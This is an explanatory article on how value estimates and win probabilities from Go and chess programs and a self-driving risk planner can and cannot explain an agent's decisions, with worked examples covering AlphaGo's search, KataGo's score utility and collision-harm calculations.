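# Value Estimates and Win Probabilities as Explanations of an AI Agent's Decisions

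## What value estimates are and what explanations after the fact are for

Many AI agents, from Go programs to self-driving cars, compute a numerical estimate of how well things will go if they take a given action. They use these estimates to choose actions or to learn. The estimates also end up in the agents' logs, where people look for an explanation after a surprising decision. Suppose a Go program plays a move that no professional understands, and its log lists a 62% chance of winning for that move and 55% for the move everybody expected. Anyone who reads the log learns that the program rated its own move seven percentage points higher, but may still not know what the move is for. Whether the log explains the move depends on what the two percentages mean and what the reader wanted to learn from them.

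Researchers call this kind of account a post-hoc explanation. It comes after the decision and concerns a system that was not built to be readable.

### From rewards to win probabilities

An agent is a system that chooses actions in sequence to reach a goal. Its policy, written π, is the rule, often a neural network, that maps a situation *s* (a "state") to an action or to probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the designer expresses the goal as a reward *R*, a number that the agent receives after each step. The agent tries to maximise the sum of rewards from now on, the return:

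$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a γ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a state is the average return from that state onward if the agent follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The action value, or Q-value, is the average return if the agent takes one particular action *a* now and follows π afterwards:

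$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}(S_{t+1}) \mid s, a\big]$$

The brackets hold the next reward plus the discounted value of the state to which the action leads.

A win probability is a special case of a value estimate. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, with no discount, its average return is 1 × P(win) + 0 × P(loss) = P(win). *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach to Play Calling in Football* (2021) interprets its values this way for American football, with 1 for a certain win and 0 for a certain defeat. Some game programs count a loss as −1 instead. On that scale, a value of 0.24 corresponds to a 62% win probability if draws are ignored.

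The two figures in the Go log are therefore action values, one for each move. Action values depend on the policy being followed, so 62% is the chance of winning if the program itself plays on against the kind of opponent the calculation assumes. A human who took over after the strange move would have a different chance, probably a lower one. The figures are also estimates, because nobody can compute the true *V* or *Q* for a Go position. The program relies instead on a critic (a network trained to output value estimates, often only to help train a separate policy) or on tree search, which explores possible continuations and averages the estimates of the positions they reach. An agent can also act without value estimates, since its policy alone determines what it does.

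### Calibration

If the log gives 62%, the least one can ask is that positions with that figure lead to a win about 62% of the time. This property is calibration. In the general form that appears in van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a predictor *f* is calibrated if

$$f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$$

where *X* is the case at hand and *Y* is what happens. For a game, *Y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They extend the idea to value functions, where the final result may lie far off, by comparing each estimate with the estimate one step later:

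$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)]$$

Here *S′* is the next state. While a game is still going on, this means that across all the positions the program puts at 62%, its estimates one step later should also average 62%.

Van der Laan and Kallus call calibration a minimal requirement that doesn't guarantee accuracy, because errors on single states can cancel out within a group. Suppose that half of the positions in the 62% group are worth 80% and the other half 44%. The group averages 62%, so the program is perfectly calibrated there, but every estimate is off by 18 points. A calibrated program can therefore rank two moves in the wrong order, which is a problem if someone offers that ranking as the explanation.

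A single loss also does little to show that an estimate was wrong. If a live win probability is calibrated and the favourite starts at 90% or below, the eventual loser will have reached 90% or higher at some point in about 11% of games, according to the calculation in *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026). So the Go program's 62% estimate may have been sound even if the program loses after its strange move.

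### What people want after a decision

People who ask for an explanation after the fact may want to know what happened, why the agent took one action rather than another, what it will do next, or whether its decision was justified. A value estimate or win probability that helps with one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Reconstructing a decision requires the estimate that the program computed at the time, stored with the rule that turned it into a move. The estimate does not have to be right, since an engineer looking for a fault would rather have the program's wrong estimate than a better one computed the next day.

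The question "why this and not that?" calls for a contrastive explanation. To give one with value estimates, an agent has to report an estimate for each action, both based on the same assumptions about what follows. The gap between the two estimates decides the choice. In *The Explanation Game*, the philosophers Watson and Floridi show how easily an answer misses the contrast. An image classifier reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, and someone asks why the output was not 1. The answer "because the figure has no closed loops" is true and rules out 8 and 9, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose 7 over 1.

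The Go log does supply a pair, but it doesn't show how the futures after the two moves differ. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that a Q-value measures how good an action is without capturing how or why, and that in general nobody can recover the expected future from it. They prove this with a small example. An agent chooses between two branches, and each leads to a second choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. The best total is 2 on either branch, so someone who sees only the value 2 at the start cannot tell which route the agent expects to follow. Similarly, 62% in Go could mean a quiet lead in territory or a wild fight that succeeds about three times in five.

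The proof concerns what can be extracted from the value estimate alone, so it is less of a problem for someone who has the whole agent and can run it forward in a simulator. But a forward run shows what the agent does now. Yau and colleagues point out that this can differ from what the agent learned to expect in training, for instance if the environment has changed since.

To predict an agent's decisions, a user would need more than a pair of estimates. They would need estimates for many situations, and these would have to vary in a pattern that a person can learn. Watson and Floridi, who write about classifiers and other predictive models, not agents, come close to making prediction the test of an explanation. In their imagined game, Bob helps Alice understand one output of an opaque model, and he succeeds when she can correctly predict the model's outputs for similar inputs. Two percentages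 for one Go position would do little to help Alice make such predictions.

Justifying a decision means showing that it was acceptable, which takes more than showing how it came about. The number has to be accurate for the case in question, it has to measure what the people affected care about, and somebody has to have settled how good is good enough. Win probabilities make the second condition easy to forget. Watson and Floridi give the example of Jones, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He scores carrying it at 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home at −2 and 0. At even odds of rain, carrying it has an expected score of 0 and leaving it −1, so he should carry it. If the chance of rain drops to 10%, the scores are −0.8 and −0.2, so he should leave it. The −0.2 combines a belief about the weather with a preference about getting wet. Someone could dispute either,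 but nobody can separate them by looking at the total. In Go, the rules settle the preference because every win counts the same, so only the belief is open to dispute. When a self-driving car weighs a small risk of injury against a delay, its estimate also combines a belief with a preference, but other people bear the consequences.

A true and simple reason can also fail to address the complaint. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends only to applicants who are white or wealthy. It rejects a poor black woman and tells her the reason was her finances. This is accurate, since she would have got the loan if she had more money. Her race would be an equally accurate reason, and it is the one that matters to her and to a regulator. Similarly, "The program rated the move higher" may be accurate but unhelpful.

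A number built for one purpose may not work for another. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) covers run chases in the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition. It recommends using a calibrated model to report the chance of winning and a different model to credit players with changes in that chance. The model used for credit ranks players robustly, but its probabilities are off by as much as 11 percentage points in close situations.

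### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

"Because its value was higher" explains why an agent chose an action, but not why the value is 62%, which can matter a good deal. Watson and Floridi describe an image classifier that labelled every horse in its training data correctly because all the horse pictures carried a small watermark, and then failed on new horses. A value estimate can be right for equally poor reasons, and you can't tell this from the number alone.

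*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the clearest account of what there is to explain. It separates an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), the outcomes of that behaviour (above all the expected return) and predictions of those outcomes. The agent or an outside observer may make these predictions, possibly from information that the agent never used in choosing. For each of the three, the paper divides the credit among the features of the situation using Shapley values, a method from game theory. One imagines revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes.

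The running example is a car that navigates by road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The car uses only the directions. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. The arrow explains this behaviour but doesn't affect the outcome, because the left-hand road is just as short. The distance on the sign doesn't influence the car's choice, but an observer who wants to estimate how the trip will go would look at it first.

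A starker case is an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero in every position. In one of these positions, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block or lose. When Beechey and colleagues explain the outcome, the opponent's two marks receive the most credit, as one would hope, but when they explain the prediction, none of the nine squares receives any, because no square helps to predict a number that never changes. A log of this agent's state values would contain only zeros, even for the position where it had to block. The action values would show the danger, with 0 for the blocking square and, if a loss counts as −1, −1 for every other move. An investigator who can keep only one kind of value should keep the action values, including those of the moves the agent rejected.

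The credits need careful interpretation because they depend on what one assumes the agent would do if it could not see a feature. Under the assumption that Beechey and colleagues prefer, direction and distance share the credit for the right turn equally, although by their own description the car ignores distance. Both get credit because either feature is enough to tell an observer what the car will do on this route. They mention an alternative that gives an unused feature zero credit but requires querying the agent about situations that cannot occur.

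### Faithful and merely plausible accounts

An explanation that credits a feature the car ignores is not faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful explanation of a decision therefore names what produced it. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that led to the output. For example, a Go commentator may persuade professionals that the strange move prepares an attack on the left side, even if the program computed no such attack.

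Checking for faithfulness is harder than defining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and notes that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised. Even serious checks can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, including sufficiency (whether the model keeps its output when it sees only the features the explanation cites) and comprehensiveness (whether it loses its output without them). For example, a variant of the road-sign car might turn right if it sees either the arrow or the distance of 10 miles. The explanation "It turned because of the arrow" passes the sufficiency test, since the arrow alone produces the turn, but fails the comprehensiveness test because the car also turns right without the arrow. Shanklin and colleagues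 conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which test to use, and that whoever picks one has to justify it by how people will use the explanation.

"It played the move because 62 is more than 55" is a narrower claim than a list of features, and it can be tested more directly. We can swap the two estimates inside the program, changing nothing else, and see whether it now plays the expected move. If it does, the estimates caused the choice. If it still plays the strange move, because a separate policy picked it and a critic only supplied the figures for the log, the explanation was plausible but false.

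## How game programs compute and use win probabilities

Swapping two moves' win estimates is a fair test for a program that plays the move with the highest estimate. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, uses win estimates to guide a search of possible continuations, then plays the move that the search visited most often. Swapping two estimates after the search would not change AlphaGo's move, but swapping them from the start would change which continuations it explores. What a win rate in AlphaGo's log explains therefore depends on how the search used it.

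### One move in AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chooses a move by running a long series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves down a tree of continuations, evaluates the position it reaches and carries the result back up the tree. For every move in the tree, AlphaGo stores a prior probability *P*, a visit count *N* and an action value *Q*.

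The prior comes from the policy network, which DeepMind trained on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs to predict which move the human had played. The network was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A prior of 40% is its estimate that a strong human would choose the move four times in ten, not an estimate of who is winning.

At each position on the way down, the simulation takes the move with the highest sum of action value and bonus:

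$$a = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + U(s,a)\big], \qquad U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

This rule is called PUCT. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores, and the sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as that move gets more visits. The simulations mostly follow the policy network early in the search and the action values later.

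AlphaGo evaluates the position at the edge of the tree in two ways. The value network, a critic in the sense used above, estimates the result directly. A playout continues the game to the end with a crude policy that takes only 2 microseconds to choose a move and matches the human move 24% of the time. AlphaGo averages the two results equally. If the value network gives 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1 and the playout ends in a win (1), the evaluation is 0.7. Every move on the path to that position gets one more visit, and its *Q* becomes the average of all evaluations from searches that included it.

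After searching, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest action value because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. A few lucky evaluations can give a move a high average value without giving it many visits. If the most visited move and the highest-valued move differ, the version of AlphaGo that played matches searches longer before moving. AlphaGo resigns when it estimates that every move has less than a 10% chance of winning.

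### What AlphaGo Zero and KataGo changed

AlphaGo's equal weighting of its value network and playouts was an engineering choice. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the version that combined them reached an Elo rating of 2,890, against 2,416 with playouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. But combining them makes the win percentage hard to interpret. If the value network estimates a 68% chance of winning and the playouts give 56%, AlphaGo reports 62%, which is not the chance of winning for either the kind of player the value network assumes or the kind the playouts simulate.

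AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, dropped the playouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the two networks with one that outputs both move probabilities and a value. They trained it only on games the program played against itself, to predict the winner and the moves that the search settled on. A prior in AlphaGo Zero therefore predicts the result of the program's own search, rather than a human's move as in AlphaGo. In competitive play, the program still used the same selection rule and chose the most-visited move.

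KataGo is an open-source Go program that many players use to study their games. As Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, it keeps the PUCT search without playouts. Most programs that learn by self-play maximise only the probability of winning, but KataGo also gives some weight to the score margin. Its search therefore uses an average utility in which win probability is the largest part. Its network also predicts the final score, the uncertainty of that score and which player will own each point on the board.

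### Why a program may play the move with the lower win rate

Suppose a program of this type has run 1,000 simulations. Move A has 820 visits and a win rate of 62%. Move B has 30 visits and a win rate of 64%, and the other moves share the remaining 150. The program plays A. Someone who sees only the two percentages would think it had picked the worse move.

B's estimate is less reliable than A's because it rests on far fewer visits. One more evaluation, at 34%, would lower B's average by a point, to 63%, but would lower A's by only 0.03 points. Even heavily searched estimates can move by more than the gap between A and B. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a 2018 forum thread, the Go player Spight compared two computer analyses of the same game, one with twice as many playouts as the other. After he corrected for the typical shift between them, the win rates differed by three points or more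 in 11 of 137 positions.

To see how A came by its visits, one needs the priors. Say the policy network gave A 40% and B 2%. On the scale from −1 to 1, the action values are 0.24 and 0.28. With *c* = 1.1, the constant in KataGo, the selection rule gives:

$$\text{A: } 0.24 + 1.1 \times 0.40 \times \frac{\sqrt{1000}}{821} \approx 0.257$$

$$\text{B: } 0.28 + 1.1 \times 0.02 \times \frac{\sqrt{1000}}{31} \approx 0.302$$

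So the next simulation would go to B. If B had stood at 64% all along, the search would have visited it far more than 30 times. Its estimate must have been lower for most of the search and overtaken A's only shortly before time ran out.

Two different histories fit these figures, and both give B an average of 64%. In the first, B's first two visits averaged 50% and the next 28 averaged 65%, so B may well be the better move and the search found it too late. In the second, the first two visits averaged 50%, the next 22 averaged 74%, and the last six averaged 32% because the search had just found a strong reply, so B is probably a mistake. The first history resembles what *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found for moves that players consider brilliant. Their predicted win chance tends to be low when the program has searched only 10 positions, and it rises as the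 search grows.

Unlike the percentages, the principal variation (in AlphaGo, the path with the most visits) shows the reply the program predicted and what it would play next, so a human can dispute it move by move. Silver and colleagues published this line for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, together with the priors, the share of simulations each move received, and separate estimates from the value network and the playouts. Fan Hui played a different reply, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. The line is less reliable for a move that has been searched only a little. In B's second history, the most visited reply is still the harmless one, so the line would leave out the refutation.

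An investigator also has to know the rule for the final choice, because different rules can pick different moves from the same figures. AlphaGo would have extended its search here, since visits and values disagree. In its test matches, KataGo used a lower confidence bound, which rates each move by the low end of the range in which its value probably lies. Suppose single evaluations have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the program subtracts two standard errors. A then scores about 61% and B about 58.5%, so the program would again choose A. But if B had 300 visits at 64%, its bound would be about 62%, and the program would play B even though A still had far more visits. As a contributor to Spight's thread pointed out, the evaluations come from related positions, so a simple formula like this understates the uncertainty. The choice can also be partly random. For the first 30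 moves of its training games, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and would play A 82% of the time and B 3% of the time.

It would therefore be false to say that the program played A because A had the higher win rate. Saying that it played A because A had the most visits would be true but would explain little. A fuller explanation is that the policy network gave A a higher prior, A kept scoring well during the search, and B's estimate overtook A's too late for B to catch up in visits. This explanation requires the priors, visit counts and value estimates, and preferably a record of how they changed during the search. Methods that build explanations from the search tree start from these records.

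### Whose chance of winning it is

A win probability describes a game between two particular players, and those players differ from program to program. For AlphaGo's value network, they are two copies of a policy network that choose moves without any search and are much weaker than AlphaGo itself. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016 learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. In AlphaGo Zero, both players search, running 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. KataGo's training games used a full search on only a quarter of the turns and a much smaller one on the rest.

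The figure therefore refers to a game between players of roughly the program's own strength, playing at the speed used in training. Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 Elo points for the network alone to 5,185 with five seconds per move.

Spight argued that when a Go program gave White a 60% win rate, this did not mean White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games played from that position under known conditions. Another contributor replied that AlphaGo Zero's training aims at roughly this. The network is trained to output 1 for each position from a won game and 0 for each position from a lost one. If similar positions lead to a win two times in three, its output settles near two thirds. Spight called this a plausible theory that still needed testing.

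His doubt is well founded for AlphaGo, whose percentage combines estimates based on two kinds of player. The reply describes AlphaGo Zero better, but only if the percentage refers to similar positions, because the network almost never sees the same position twice after the opening. A third contributor suspected that if a program replayed one position many times, it would usually win nearly all the games or nearly none, since strong programs vary their play so little. On that view, 62% describes a group of positions that the network treats as similar, and the position on the board may be far more one-sided than 62%. With perfect play, every position in Go is a certain win or a certain loss, so any figure in between reflects the limits of the players or of the estimate.

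This also limits what a human player can learn from a win rate. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* compared a network trained by self-play with Maia, a chess network that imitates human play. The estimates for brilliant moves remained much lower with Maia, even after more search. The win rate also doesn't describe games against an opponent who plays quite unlike the program, and later attacks on KataGo exploited this.

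### Turning chess scores into chances

Draws complicate win probabilities in chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned its move probabilities and value estimates entirely from self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had. It counted a draw as half a win. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from the project behind LCZero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, explains that counting draws this way turns a probability of winning into an expected score. A score of 62% could mean 62 wins and 38 losses in 100 games, or 24 wins and 76 draws, and someone deciding whether to take a risk would want to know which. LCZero's networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019.

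Most chess programs instead report a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Stockfish, the program that most websites use for analysis, once treated +100 as an advantage worth one pawn. The chess site Lichess converts the score as follows:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{centipawns}}} - 1\right)$$

For +100, the exponential is about 0.692, so the result is 50 + 50 × 0.182, or 59.1%. Lichess fitted the curve to real games and uses games between players rated about 2300 as its benchmark. Lichess calls the figure a chance of winning, but it behaves like an expected score because the two sides' percentages always add up to 100, with no separate percentage for draws.

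Stockfish itself now ties its scale to games against itself, and +100 means a 50% chance of a win. Its developers introduced this definition in November 2022, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), and have refitted the underlying curve several times since. The curve has the form

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a - x)/b}}, \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a + x)/b}}$$

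where *x* is Stockfish's internal score and draws make up the rest. The parameters in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) give *a* ≈ 304 and *b* ≈ 61 for a position with about three quarters of the material still on the board. With these values the curve reproduces the draw rate of 98.7% that the developers list for a score of zero. A displayed +100 corresponds to *x* = *a*, so the exponent for a win is zero and the probability is exactly one half. The probability of a loss is below 0.01%.

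| Displayed score | Lichess "Win%" | Stockfish win / draw / loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.7% / 98.7% / 0.7% |
| +100 | 59.1% | 50% / 50% / under 0.01% |
| +200 | 67.6% | 99.3% / 0.7% / under 0.01% |

If a draw counts as half a win, Stockfish's +100 corresponds to an expected score of 75%, well above Lichess's 59%. Both figures can be correct, because Stockfish rarely loses a large advantage when playing itself, while people rated 2300 often do. A commentator who says that a move "lowered the winning chances by 15 points" therefore has to say what kind of players the estimate is based on.

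The scale also changes over time. After the refit of 1 September 2026, a position that Stockfish had shown as +78 appears as roughly +100. Lichess's formula, if left unadjusted, then gives that position 59.1% instead of 57.1%. The refit changed only the displayed scores and probabilities, not how Stockfish chooses its moves. A log of displayed scores is therefore hard to interpret later without knowing which version of the program produced them.

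### The odds against move 37

The best-known number in computer Go, "one in ten thousand", comes from the second game of the 2016 match. AlphaGo's 37th move, a placement on the fifth line that professionals did not expect, astonished the commentators. After the game, DeepMind's David Silver looked up the program's calculations and found the figure. It was the prior, the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move, not AlphaGo's chance of winning or the chance that AlphaGo itself would choose the move.

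Move 37's prior of 0.0001 explains why the move was surprising, but it counted against choosing the move. In the PUCT formula, a move with that prior gets a bonus 4,000 times smaller than a move with a prior of 40% and the same number of visits. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome so low a prior. Explaining move 37 therefore requires its action value, visit count and expected continuation.

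DeepMind used the network trained to imitate people for the priors in AlphaGo's search because AlphaGo played better with it than with a stronger policy network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single best one. In AlphaGo Zero or KataGo, a prior of one in ten thousand would mean that the network predicted its own search was very unlikely to choose the move, and would carry no information about human players.

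### Giving away points and running out of numbers

Win probabilities explain one habit that looks like bad play. For a program that maximises only its chance of winning, a half-point victory is worth as much as a fifty-point one. Suppose it is far ahead and has two options. One keeps a lead of about 20 points and wins 95% of the time. The other gives up most of that lead to settle a dangerous fight, and wins by about 3 points 97% of the time. The program takes the second option, which looks like a waste of 17 points to a spectator who counts territory. The two percentages explain the choice, because they show that the program gave up points it did not need for a slightly safer win.

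The explanation works because the puzzle was about the program's goal, which the win probability expresses. It also requires a real difference between the two estimates. If both moves have an estimated win probability of 99.5%, the program may have given up the points for no reason, since keeping them was not part of its goal.

Win probabilities near 0% or 100% barely distinguish one move from another. DeepMind had this problem in 2024 with a chess network that played without search and chose moves by predicted win percentage. When every move scored near 99%, the percentages were too close to separate them. Under Lichess's formula, a move that loses 300 centipawns in an equal position lowers Win% from 50 to about 25, while the same loss at +1300 lowers it from 99.2 to 97.5. Lichess grades moves by these drops, so the first move gets an accuracy of 31% and the second gets 93%.

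This is an advantage for Lichess, because the second mistake hardly ever changes the result. But it is a serious gap for someone who wants to know why a program chose one winning move over another, since the differences that remain may be smaller than the errors in the estimates. The same problem arises when a program is losing, because every move looks equally hopeless.

### Why KataGo's points helped players

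KataGo fills much of this gap with its estimate of the final score. Two moves may both have a 99% win probability, but if one leads to a win by 31 points and the other by 24, a player can see that the second is seven points worse. Go players also count points during a game, so they can check the estimate against their own. A contributor to Spight's thread had asked for such a feature in 2018. He wrote that an expected score would teach more than a win rate and would remain useful even with an infinitely strong program, whose win rates would all be 0 or 1.

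The map of predicted ownership shows where the points are, and it can distinguish positions that have the same win rate. Early in a game, most of the board is undecided, but if the result depends on one fight, the uncertainty should be concentrated around the groups in that fight, which shows a student which part of the board to study.

Wu found that predicting score and ownership also helps the program learn. Without these predictions, training to the same strength took about 1.65 times as long. He suggests that the ownership result directly shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which is otherwise hard to infer from a win or loss alone. A person reviewing a lost game also has to work out which part of the board they misjudged. However, Wu measured the program's playing strength and did not test whether human players learn more from points than from percentages.

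KataGo also uses the score in choosing moves, which Wu added to make it more useful for analysing human games and for games with a handicap. To the value of winning (1) or losing (−1) it adds

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c_{\text{score}} \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where *x* is the final margin, *x*₀ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search and *b* is the width of the board. For most of the main training run, *c*<sub>score</sub> was 0.4. The curve flattens far from *x*₀, so the program has little reason to chase unlikely large gains. On a full board, giving up five points costs about 0.066 if the score is certain. Since a change of one percentage point in the win probability is worth 0.02, KataGo would accept that loss only if it raised its chance of winning by more than about 3.3 points. In the example of the dangerous fight, an extra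 two percentage points of safety would not buy a sacrifice of 17 points, and KataGo would keep the larger lead. The win rates alone would then give the wrong explanation of its move, because the margin decided it.

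## How driving systems estimate collision, injury and survival

A self-driving car has no final score to predict, but a planner can look a few seconds ahead and estimate how likely a collision is and how badly it would hurt people. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a research planner from the Technical University of Munich that does this openly. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The planner computes this product for every road user on every trajectory it considers, a trajectory being a path with a speed at each moment. It then chooses in four steps:

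1. It generates many candidate trajectories and computes the risks on each.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It takes the best level that contains any candidates and computes a cost for each of them.
4. It follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step and starts again.

### From predicted positions to a collision probability

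The candidates all start from the car's current position and speed, but differ in how far they move sideways and what speed they reach. In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) ends them all after two seconds, because looking further ahead took more computing time without noticeably improving the planning.

A neural network predicts where the other road users will be during those two seconds. From their past positions and an image of the road map, it outputs a most likely position for every tenth of a second and a normal distribution around it. The collision probability at a given moment is roughly the part of that distribution that falls within the outline of the planner's own car:

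$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(X,Y)\,dX\,dY$$

Here *f* is the predicted density, adjusted for the length of the other vehicle, and the limits are the edges of the planner's car.

*p* covers only uncertainty about where other road users will go, so a pedestrian the sensors miss adds nothing to it. The network predicts from past positions, not from the trajectory under consideration, so *p* leaves out the chance that another driver sees the car merging and brakes. Since the planner replans at every time step, the car rarely drives the whole two seconds it has just evaluated. *p* therefore assumes that the car sticks to its plan and that other drivers don't respond to it, much as a Go program's win rate assumes particular players.

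### From impact to injury

To estimate harm, the planner first computes how much the collision would change each road user's speed. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_B^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha + v_A^2$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the collision angle and *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the speed of one road user relative to the other. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

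A second formula turns this change into a harm value *H* between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to fit the coefficients to crash records from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They fitted one model for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm from the same change in speed. The term *c*<sub>area</sub> accounts for which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

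In the records, a crash on the driver's side looks worse than the same crash on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger corrected this by making the two sides symmetrical. The correction prevents the planner from assigning less harm to hitting a passenger than to hitting a driver, but it presumably overstates the harm when the driver is alone and the impact is on the empty side.

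### Why H is not a chance of survival

The regression predicts the probability of an injury rated 3 (serious) or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades a person's worst injury. An *H* of 0.3 therefore means that about three in ten such crashes seriously injure or kill someone. *H* doesn't show how many of those crashes are fatal, so 1 − *H*, or 70%, is not the probability of survival. If one in ten of the seriously injured people died, the chance of surviving the crash would be 97%, and if one in three died, it would be 90%.

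The ranking can also be wrong. If serious injuries killed pedestrians more often than car occupants, two crashes with the same *H* would have different survival rates. A planner that minimised deaths might then choose differently from one that minimised *H*.

Geisslinger and colleagues' measure counts every injury above the threshold the same, so in effect it treats death, lifelong disability and a serious injury that heals as equally bad. They did not want to decide whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is worse, but counting the two equally doesn't really avoid that decision.

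### A worked choice, and how it reverses

For each road user, the planner takes the highest risk at any moment of the trajectory *u*:

$$R(u) = \max_t \; p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

Geisslinger uses the maximum because the probabilities at successive moments depend on one another. As a result, driving close beside a cyclist for two seconds gets the same estimated risk as driving equally close for a tenth of a second.

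Suppose a lorry has stopped in the car's lane. Trajectory A goes round it through the oncoming lane, with a 2% chance of a fast collision (*H* = 0.3). Trajectory B brakes hard, with a 5% chance that the car behind will run into it at low speed (*H* = 0.05). The risks to the people in the car are:

$$R_A = 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.006, \qquad R_B = 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

Braking is more than twice as likely as going round the lorry to end in a collision, but it carries less than half the risk, so a planner that minimises risk will brake. If drivers following this closely actually hit the car in front 15% of the time, the true risk of braking is 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075, and going round the lorry would have been safer. Going round is safer whenever the true probability of a collision from braking exceeds 12%, which is 2.4 times the estimate.

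Underestimating *H* by the same factor would have the same effect, so a log should store *p* and *H* separately, not just their product. "It braked because 0.0025 is less than 0.006" would be a faithful explanation in either case, but it would justify braking only if the estimates were accurate enough.

Typical risks are far lower than in this example. In Geisslinger's simulations, the average risk to the car itself was about 0.00003.

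The maximum acceptable risk, *R*<sub>max</sub>, can also decide the choice. For this test, the planner combines the risks to its own car from different road users, treating them as independent:

$$R_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i)$$

In the lorry example, each trajectory has only one possible collision, so the figures stay the same. If *R*<sub>max</sub> were 0.005, braking would be the only valid option under the mistaken estimates, however much time going round would save. Under the corrected estimates, both options exceed the limit. The planner then uses only the risk part of its cost function, ignoring travel time and comfort, and its choice depends on how that part is weighted.

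Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of *R*<sub>max</sub> open because they regard it as a question for society. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set it. A limit of zero would leave the car unable to drive. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023) tested the limit in 2,000 simulated scenarios and found that lowering it can reduce risk.

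### The value judgements inside the cost

When valid trajectories exist, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost combines four principles. In Geisslinger's thesis it is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{N} J_R$$

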